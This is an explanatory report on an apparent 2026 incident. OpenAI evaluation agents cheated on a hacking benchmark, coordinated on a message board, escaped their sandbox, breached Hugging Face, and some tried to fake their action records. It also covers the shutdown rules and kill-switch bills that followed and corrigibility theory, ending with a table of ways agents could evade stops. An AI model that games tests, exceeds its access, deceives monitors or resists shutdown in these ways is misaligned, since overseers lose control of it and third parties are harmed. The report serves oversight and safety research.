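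The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

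The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had already found a way to get the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got the answers, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the program worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the search gained them nothing because OpenAI's version of the program did not check this.

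### A record of the stops

All times are in UTC.

| Date and time | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed, but no stop followed |
| June 26, 20:15 | Gained administrator access to an internal service | |
| June 27 | Kept that access | On-call staff investigated an alert and advised that no stop was needed |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Staff took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
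| July 7 | | Staff resumed the evaluations |
| July 8, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | |
| July 11, 04:38 | Got the first confidential data out of Hugging Face | |
| July 11, 16:07 | Ran their first command on a Hugging Face server | |
| July 12 | Gained administrator-level access to several clusters (groups of servers) | |
| July 13 | | Hugging Face locked the agents out |
| July 19, 12:03 | Were breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems | Staff received an alert |
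| July 19, 17:37 | | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | | OpenAI blocked the evaluation outright and told Hugging Face |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

### Where the time went

OpenAI doesn't give the hour of the June 27 alert, or say when on July 19 staff decided to act, so some of these delays are ranges.

| Trouble | Time to detect it | Time to decide | Time to carry out the stop |
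|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into an internal service, June 26 | 4 to 28 hours | Staff decide against a stop | No stop |
| Agents still control that service | 9 days | Less than a day | Less than a day |
| Agents regain internet access, July 8 | 11.5 days | Up to 5.5 hours | Up to 10 days |

An ordinary stop button would have been quick enough if someone had pressed it, so the agents' speed was not the main problem. The agents regained internet access more than three days before they got any data out of Hugging Face, and people had about two weeks to respond after the alert on June 27.

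Only the last stage was fast. The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, between a Saturday afternoon and early Sunday morning. A team that waited until Monday to read its alerts would have seen them only after the agents had gained this access.

On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents probing the internal network. The responders traced the probing to ExploitGym and identified the message board, but wrongly advised that the evaluation could continue. A hacking test produces alarming traffic by design, which may have made the activity look normal. The leaders who handled the next incident, eight days later, did not know about the message board.

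On July 5, staff acted within a day, but they stopped only the internal service and its credentials. Revoking the credentials failed to contain the agents, which found other routes to the internet and later obtained the means to issue their own credentials. A credential issuer therefore has to be out of its agents' reach. Staff had also replaced the service, which erased the message board but left the research model unchanged. That model had been in training while an earlier board was working, and OpenAI thinks the training rewarded agents for this kind of collaboration. The first agents in the METR data started at around 21:00 on July 7, and OpenAI's logs show agents on a public website about three hours later.

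The alert on July 19 concerned a new break-in at OpenAI and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack by itself. OpenAI staff began stopping the evaluation 5 hours and 34 minutes later. An agent taking 2 actions a second can take about 40,000 in that time. At 14:43, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. The alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. June 27 and July 5 also fell on a weekend. The timing may explain part of the delay, though OpenAI doesn't give a reason for it.

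Reaching a safe state took much longer than halting the agents. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 message-board folders. OpenAI then began rebuilding the affected cluster. It believed it had shut down the whole model family by July 23, but found one more version running and shut that down on July 29.

The clean-up matters because agents can use what earlier agents leave behind. On July 19, agents running on a different model found key material that other runs had produced in the earlier break-in, and used it to regain administrator access.

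### The agents that stopped at 1:30 a.m.

Activity on the message board fell sharply before Hugging Face locked anyone out. At around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and all 11 of the attack's leading coordinators were inactive by early that day. Each agent had a budget that limited how much work it could do. If the agents stopped because they had used up their budgets, an ordinary default limit had done more to stop the attack by then than OpenAI's staff had.

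Wijk and colleagues don't think the agents stopped because they reached a fixed running time. The agents belonged to two batches that started at different times, so a fixed running time would not have ended both at once. The agents also did not discuss a moment when many of them would run out together. The investigators think the agents were "likely killed by an unexpected external process". A crash or a routine restart would be consistent with this, but the investigators don't know what the process was and did not examine the ends of those runs to confirm their explanation.

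The attack continued later on July 12, when the remaining agents collected more Hugging Face credentials from servers in four regions. Early on July 13, they downloaded private source code. Hugging Face locked them out that day and got Modal, a cloud company, to close a customer's workspace that the agents had been using as a base. One agent that lost its access thought the error meant the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another considered getting a new access token.

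A shorter limit on each run would have helped, since some agents had budgets that lasted for days. But the message board made individual limits much less effective. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a far larger budget, and that agent went on to direct hundreds of others. A limit on the whole evaluation, including its shared storage as well as its agents, would have been harder to outlast.

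Some agents also took more risks as their budgets ran down. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. A few left behind programs that reported to the board after their runs ended.

These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had the right to remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they caught those agents making mistakes. The stop at 01:30 is more certain than the accounts of what individual agents in the transcripts intended, because it shows clearly in the data on when runs ended.

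### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced new rules on August 18. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a detection. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

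Under the new rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on June 27 they needed a reason to stop it. The monitoring covers all evaluations and all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

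If an alert takes the full 30 minutes and the decision takes another 30, an agent has an hour to keep acting. At 2 actions a second, one agent would take 7,200 actions in that hour, and 700 agents would take about 5 million. The hour starts when the system finds the activity, which may be well after the activity began.

A person still has to carry out the pause, so if nobody answers the page, the agents keep running. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically when paged staff don't respond "within a short period of time". That would work like a train's alerter, but only once a page had gone out. If the monitor missed the activity, nobody would be paged and the automatic stop wouldn't trigger.

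The agents in July had their own stop rules, which let work continue unless an agent objected. They used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to manage shared equipment, and sometimes obeyed them. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. A machine that runs until it receives a stop command has the same default.

OpenAI's end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser ones. It is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible. A model that does this reliably would need fewer emergency stops, but they would still be necessary for cases where the training fails.

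### The rule against the timeline

OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began when the agents first accessed confidential data, at 04:38 on July 11, the page would have gone out by 04:38 on July 10. With half an hour for the decision, the rule would have paused the agents by 05:08, more than four hours before 09:41, when they found the Hugging Face credentials they later used.

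The page might not have protected everyone, because the agents first ran code in the Modal customer's workspace at 08:30 on July 9, about 20 hours before the latest time the page could have gone out. Whether the customer would have escaped depends on how much more than a day OpenAI means.

The rule would also have made a large difference on July 19. Staff would have had to explain the 12:03 alert or pause the evaluation by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. Ending the run if nobody answered would have been just as useful at 5 a.m. on a Sunday.

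On June 27, the responders answered the alert, so a rule triggered by silence would not have applied. The alert was accurate and they roughly understood what was happening, but they judged that the activity didn't require a stop. If staff may dismiss an alert as false because a hacking test is expected to look like hacking, the 30-minute rule would have changed nothing. The rule works only if any crossing of the boundary makes the alert true, regardless of why the agents crossed it.

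The 30-minute limit also doesn't cover restarts. Staff resumed the evaluations on July 7, two days after the revocation. They had fixed one weakness but did not understand how the agents had been communicating. Under HSE's principle that a tripped system should stay off until someone has found the cause, the evaluations would have stayed off for longer. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules on who may approve a restart.

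The estimate of more than a day also relies on hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor's ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident and then judged it on the same incident. That shows the monitor can catch a repeat, but not how well it would catch a different kind of attack. The events of June 27 also showed that paging someone only begins the process of stopping the agents.

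The estimate also leaves out how many other times the monitor would have paged staff. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in those evaluations. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of 20,000 runs, staff would have 20 false alerts to investigate. At 30 minutes each, that is 10 hours of work, and people who spend their weekends checking false alerts may start to check them carelessly.

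The monitor relies partly on agents writing down what they are doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real motives. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told the magazine that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. The July agents' reasoning was unusually easy to read. Many aimed to fake the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small successful tests of this, but the agents showed little sign of disguising their reasoning.

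The most important finding may be that OpenAI had chain-of-thought monitors before the incident but had not connected them to these evaluations. It was using them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. Knight Capital's position limit was likewise not connected where it was needed.

### What OpenAI had in place by December

The first automatic stops that OpenAI described were for customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, says that classifiers check the reasoning and actions of its new model, Astra, and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review the action and continue. When another company's program uses Astra through the API, OpenAI's interface for software, the task simply stops.

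OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for software developers, says the automatic stop works only for API requests that let the system recognise a continuing conversation. Some other requests can trigger an alert but no stop, and an older type of request isn't covered at all, although other safety checks still apply. The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each action beforehand, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution*. An agent may therefore finish something harmful before it is stopped. The page recommends reviewing the agent's completed work.

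OpenAI moved its models into offline environments for research. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack those environments. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI's own testers to find these weaknesses than for agents to find them in a live evaluation, but the results are a reason to keep working on shutdown mechanisms as well as containment.

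OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by human response. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), highlights two of its measures. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

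The automatic stop is a trip that works without a person having to act. Its condition is also clear, like a line on a range safety officer's map, because any connection in an environment that should be entirely offline is a fault. In July, by contrast, the internal service had legitimate reasons to go online, so a monitor would have had to distinguish its ordinary downloads from the agents' requests.

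The 35-second stop would be much faster than July's, which took hours for the evaluation and days for the model family. An agent taking 2 actions a second takes 70 in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds are counted from the order to stop, and staff may first take 30 minutes to decide, except when an internet connection is detected. Ending runs when staff don't answer, or without asking them, would now save far more time than a faster cut-off.

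### Other laboratories

After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had also breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic then disagreed about whether to slow down. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model became too capable for the company to control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026.

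Such pauses give a company weeks to repair its safeguards, while the 30-minute rule and the 35-second cut-off are meant to stop agents that are already doing something wrong. A promise to pause training would not by itself have helped the person on call on June 27, who needed to know whether an agent probing the network was reason enough to end the run. Both kinds of commitment are voluntary, and a company can drop them, as Anthropic did. The kill-switch bills that followed the incident would put some duties into law.

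## The kill-switch bills of 2026

Three days after OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. The bill would require the largest AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Other politicians followed with their own proposals. As their sponsors describe them, these proposals concern stop commands, and none would require a machine to stop when no command arrives.

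### What the AI Kill Switch Act requires

Lieu's office published the text as a draft dated July 13, ten days before the bill was introduced. The draft covers any company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer told the technology news site TechTarget that few companies will reach the revenue threshold. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that.

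Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, the process by which a trained model produces its output
- end users' access to the system
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, matched to how severe and immediate the risk is. A company might slow the model, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The draft requires the Secretary only to consider these measures, so the final rule could leave them out.

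The draft sets no time limit for any of the four stops and doesn't require companies to test them before an emergency, though the rule could add both. Another clause weakens the incentive to test, because a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. As written, the clause could let a company whose off switch fails during an emergency escape a penalty by repairing the switch within that period.

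### When the government may order a stop

The Secretary may order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

- someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something its developer or operator didn't intend, which kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
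- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Unintended conduct is the only kind of incident that has to cause deaths or damage, so an order could come before anyone is hurt, but not before an incident. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but under the draft a dangerous capability alone is not enough for an order.

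This matters for both cases the sponsors cite. In one, the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because they were so good at hacking. Under the draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have had to find that a covered incident had occurred before ordering that shutdown.

The other case is the attack on Hugging Face. The draft excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The government could argue that the test ended for them when they left their isolated environment, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the exclusion still applied. The drafters probably didn't have this case in mind, since they finished the text a week before OpenAI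 told Hugging Face. They could fix the problem by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion once a system acts outside its test environment.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order, which the government then checks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails and the machine stays stopped, whereas before an order the Secretary's silence leaves it running. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

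A company could be fined up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that barely meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be severe. But a company that earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, might lose more by obeying than by paying the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

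### From the first sign to compliance

The draft does not require an automatic or default stop. If the company misses the problem, or the Secretary never hears of it, the system keeps running. Even if the Secretary orders a shutdown, the company's staff must still send the stop command. The German broadcaster DW points out that the Act would still rely on the cooperation of private companies.

The table estimates how long this chain could take. The quick case uses OpenAI's targets for an alert, a decision and a cut-off. The slow case uses the longest detection time from July and the longest reporting time that the draft allows. The times for the Secretary's decision are guesses because the draft sets no deadline for it. The times for a quick report and a slow shutdown are also guesses.

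| Step | Quick case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| The company detects the trouble and recognises an incident | 1 hour | 11.5 days |
| It reports the incident | 1 hour | 15 days |
| The Secretary consults others, decides and issues an order | 4 hours | 2 days |
| The company carries out the order | 35 seconds | 1 day |
| Total | about 6 hours | about 30 days |
| Actions by one agent at 2 a second | about 43,000 | about 5.1 million |

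The reporting deadline alone would have been too slow in July. OpenAI's staff investigated the agents' probing on June 27. If that had counted as a covered incident, the company would have had until July 12 to report it, a day after the agents took the first confidential data from Hugging Face.

But the company could stop its agents as soon as it notices the trouble, without waiting for an order. The government's power is poorly suited to an agent that can do damage in an afternoon. It is more useful against a company that refuses to stop a system or a danger that develops over weeks.

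### The other proposals

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 among the recent kill-switch proposals. It is probably the AI Emergency Button Act, which John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to fast-track on September 16. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy wanted every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, with the companies, not the government, deciding when to use it. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the fast-track request by objecting. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study could cause further delay.

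On September 24, Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the standards institute NIST develop guidelines for controlling AI agents. One of its supporters, Representative Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents running in American networks or verify who built them. Without that information, a shutdown order is of little use because nobody knows whom to send it to.

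California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on September 18. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, the order asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one. Their recommendations came out two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that companies should have verified procedures for containing their models.

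Two of the California recommendations would improve on the federal draft. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Under a 48-hour limit, a report on the June 27 probing would have been due on June 29, 12 days before the first data left Hugging Face.

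An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies to be able to shut their models down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis notes that SB 53, then a bill and now the state's main AI safety law, required companies only to disclose information about their ability to do so.

Many duties in the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, depend on what a system is used for. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire. The people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This allows for cases where switching the system off may be unsafe, but a person still has to trigger the stop.

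| Proposal or law | Who decides to stop the system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The company, or the Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | In a House committee in mid-September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | The company | Fast-track request blocked on September 16 |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kean) | Not specified in Kean's announcement | Introduced in the House on September 24 |
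| California recommendations | The company, or the state if the company refuses | Legislators can propose bills from December 7 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | Adopted in 2024, with duties phased in over several years |

The federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

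### Where a stop can act

A shutdown order has to reach whoever controls the right switch. Feldgoise and colleagues, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe several levels at which an AI system can be stopped, from the chips and buildings that run it to the software and networks it uses. A stop at each level can be narrow or broad. The table combines their examples for chips and networks with the capabilities in the AI Kill Switch Act, and adds the most likely owner of each switch.

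| Level | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a data centre | Data-centre operator |
| Network | Block one internet address | Cut the connections between many addresses | Network operator |
| Access to the model | Suspend one account | End all users' access | Developer or hosting company |
| The model | Disable one capability | Stop all inference | Developer or hosting company |

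An escaped agent may be using several companies' systems at once. In July, Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal cut off some of the agents' access, but the Act would not let the Secretary give orders to companies like these unless they met its revenue and computing thresholds. It also doesn't clearly cover a developer that only publishes its model's weights, and such a developer couldn't stop the copies that others run.

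### The case for a human order

A broad stop can hurt people who have nothing to do with the incident. If hospitals rely on a model to check prescriptions, shutting it down without warning could put patients at risk. A person can call the hospitals or move them to a backup system before stopping the model. The Act requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule. An automatic trip could allow for that risk only if someone had planned for it.

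People can also correct mistakes before they spread. A monitor that misclassifies a harmless software update as sabotage could stop a model everywhere within seconds, while an official would probably ask the developer about it first. A person who orders a shutdown can also be held responsible. Under the Act, the Secretary would have to report the finding and the resulting action to Congress, and the company could challenge the order in court.

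Several of these arguments are really about how much a stop shuts down. Suppose 100 hospitals use a model, and one agent running on the same model starts deleting a company's files. Automatically ending that agent's run wouldn't affect the hospitals, but stopping the model would affect all of them, whether a person or a program gave the command.

### The case for automatic stops

People may also be too reluctant to stop a system. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that incentives "are just not aligned to use a kill switch if you had one". A company that stops its model loses customers and falls behind its rivals, while others may bear much of the harm if the model keeps running. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, adds that people may have to decide before they have all the information. An automatic stop avoids both problems, as long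 as the company can't quietly loosen the conditions that trigger it.

Nitzberg suggests that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop if none came. Such a one-minute licence would limit a runaway agent, but a brief outage at the issuer could stop every chip that depended on it.

Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, describes a kill switch as a set of measures that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. He argues that the switches won't help companies unless they decide in advance how they will respond.

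The AI Kill Switch Act could allow this. The milder measures that the Secretary must consider would apply when there is evidence of a credible risk, and the draft doesn't say that a person has to find that evidence. A rule could therefore require a company's automated monitor to immediately slow a suspicious agent to a tenth of its usual speed until somebody has investigated. If the slowdown began at the first sign of trouble, the agent in the quick case would take about 4,300 actions before the order took effect, instead of 43,000. The rule could still let a person decide whether to shut down the whole model.

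### Who answers for an automatic stop

If an automatic stop harms someone, whoever approved its trigger is responsible. Rocket ranges already work this way, since an official approves the destruct rules before launch, and chief executives of US brokers must certify their firms' trading controls every year. An AI law could require each covered company to name an officer who approves the limits that trigger a stop, and to record every stop and every change to those limits.

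False trips would probably still draw more blame than loose limits. If a false trip takes a hospital's software offline, everyone can see what caused the harm. But if an agent steals data because a limit was too loose, the company can blame the agent or whoever left the data exposed. An officer who expects blame only for false trips will set the limits too loosely.

Lawsuits could have the opposite effect. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to Lost Coast Outpost. If such suits succeed, failing to stop an agent will be expensive too. A law could also protect companies from penalties for a false trip if they had tested the trigger and planned a safe state.

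An automatic stop can also make it easier to hold people responsible for letting a system continue, if the rules require someone to restart it under their own name and give a reason.

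## What a system gains by foreseeing its own shutdown

A train can't plan around its dead-man pedal, although its driver can. An AI agent may know about the devices that could stop it, either from its instructions or from running into them before. If a stop would keep it from finishing its task, it has a reason to act first. Anticipation means that a system changes its behaviour because it expects a shutdown device to act. A program can do this without fearing death, simply by picking whichever action is most likely to complete its task.

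### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out the shutdown problem, which is to design a capable system that stops when someone presses a button and doesn't try to influence whether they press it. They consider an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the highest average score by its own measure. For almost any goal, such an agent scores higher by continuing to run. They want a measure that meets five conditions:

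1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It gains nothing by preventing the press.
3. It gains nothing by causing the press.
4. It builds other systems only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

It is hard to set a reward for shutting down after a button press, because the agent may gain by blocking the press or causing it. Suppose the agent expects 100 points from its task and has a 30% chance of someone pressing the button. If shutting down earns 40 points, the agent expects 82 in total, and spending 5 points to block the button raises that to 95. If shutting down earns 150 points, the agent expects 115, and spending 5 points to get the button pressed raises that to 145. With the larger reward, an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that people press it.

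The agent gains nothing from either kind of interference if the reward is exactly 100. A technique called utility indifference keeps the two outcomes equal in value by adjusting the reward as the agent's prospects change. But an agent that is indifferent to the button also gains nothing by keeping it working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little effort, so the agent would not do it.

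Indifference can also distort the agent's choices, because its reward for being shut down equals what it would expect to earn if nobody pressed the button. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points if it just watches the toss. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. Its reward for being shut down then rises to 10, so it builds the arm.

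Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button. The agent would still gain from interfering, so it would search for a method the penalties don't cover.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, start from a machine that is trying to serve a person but is unsure what that person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Its options are worth:

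*act at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2*

*switch off = 0*

*defer to a person who never errs = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6*

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. If the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, then:

*defer = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e*

Deferring beats switching off as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. A person who decides by tossing a coin is wrong half the time, so deferring to them is worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show more generally that deferring is never the single best option if the person's choice is unrelated to the action's value.

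The result depends heavily on how confident the machine is that the action is good. The table varies that confidence and keeps the payoffs the same.

| Confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect person | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
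| 100% | 10 | 10 | Any error |

A machine that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone fallible, even if its certainty is mistaken. Not deferring is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine can also be so uncertain, and ask so often, that it is of little use.

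A machine gains by bypassing its human overseer only if the overseer sometimes stops good actions. If the overseer's only mistake is to let some bad actions through, deferring is never worse than acting at once. A machine that is 95% confident in an action would gain by bypassing an overseer who caught every bad action but also stopped more than about 10.5% of the good ones. Besides interrupting work, false trips can therefore give a machine a reason to avoid its overseer.

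Late answers have a similar effect. If a good action loses 11% of its value while the person is deciding, a machine that is 95% confident does better by acting at once. If the machine proceeds while it waits and the answer comes after the damage, asking is no better than acting without asking. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a game in which the person's response takes effect one round late. Asking is then worthwhile only if the harm avoided in the next round, after discounting for the delay and subtracting the cost of oversight, exceeds the cost of asking. A single irreversible action has no next round, so asking about it in this game would avoid no harm.

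Always waiting for approval may not be the best policy for a machine, even when the person overseeing it is prompt and perfectly rational, if the two know different things. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the machine knows which version the deletion code suits. If the machine always waits for approval, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code will work. The pair can do better if the machine sometimes acts without asking.

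All of these games also assume that the machine's goal is to benefit the person. A machine with a different fixed goal gains nothing from the person's judgment, so it has no such reason to leave the switch alone.

### One shutdown order or 96 renewals

With a stop command, a system that would lose by stopping has to defeat one rare event. If it can block a shutdown order 99% of the time, and the order comes once, it has a 99% chance of continuing. With permission to continue, it has to obtain every renewal that its overseer would have refused. A 15-minute credential needs 96 renewals a day. If the system has a 99% chance of improperly obtaining each one, and the attempts are independent, then:

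*chance of lasting a day = 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 38%*

Over a week, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Each attempt also gives the overseer another opportunity to notice.

The calculation assumes that one failure ends the run. If the system can try each renewal three times, its chance of lasting the day rises to 99.99%. A permission that has lapsed should therefore stay lapsed until a person restores it.

Short-lived credentials lose their advantage if one stolen key yields every renewal. An agent with a 20% chance of stealing the issuer's signing key has a 20% chance of lasting a day, a week or a year, however soon each credential expires. A monitor that can be fooled creates the same problem, because a trick that works once will probably work again. 96 checks that share a weakness are little better than one, as with identical sensors in a chemical plant.

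Frequent renewals also have the drawback of giving an agent practice at avoiding shutdown. An agent that faces 96 renewals a day gets far more practice than one that faces a stop command once a year. If developers train an agent on tasks during which its permission can lapse, they may reward whatever behavior kept the task going. They can reduce this risk by giving no credit for work done after the permission should have ended.

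### Five responses to an expected stop

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates whether a system has a reason to resist shutdown from what makes it hard to stop. It lists six properties that make stopping difficult: speed, harm that people don't notice, redundancy, people's dependence on the system, and the abilities to defend itself and to spread. The table groups the ways an agent might respond to an expected stop.

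| Response | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under the limit | Spreading out deletions so that they never exceed the hourly cap | Cap the total as well as the rate |
| Hurrying before the term ends | Making a risky change in a credential's last minutes | Save the agent's work and make pauses cheap |
| Keeping the approval signal coming | Sending the monitor reassuring but false reports | Use records that the agent can't write |
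| Moving work out of reach | Passing the task to a program on another account | End everything the agent created when its own permission ends |
| Becoming too costly to stop | Taking over work that nobody else can do | Keep a tested replacement |

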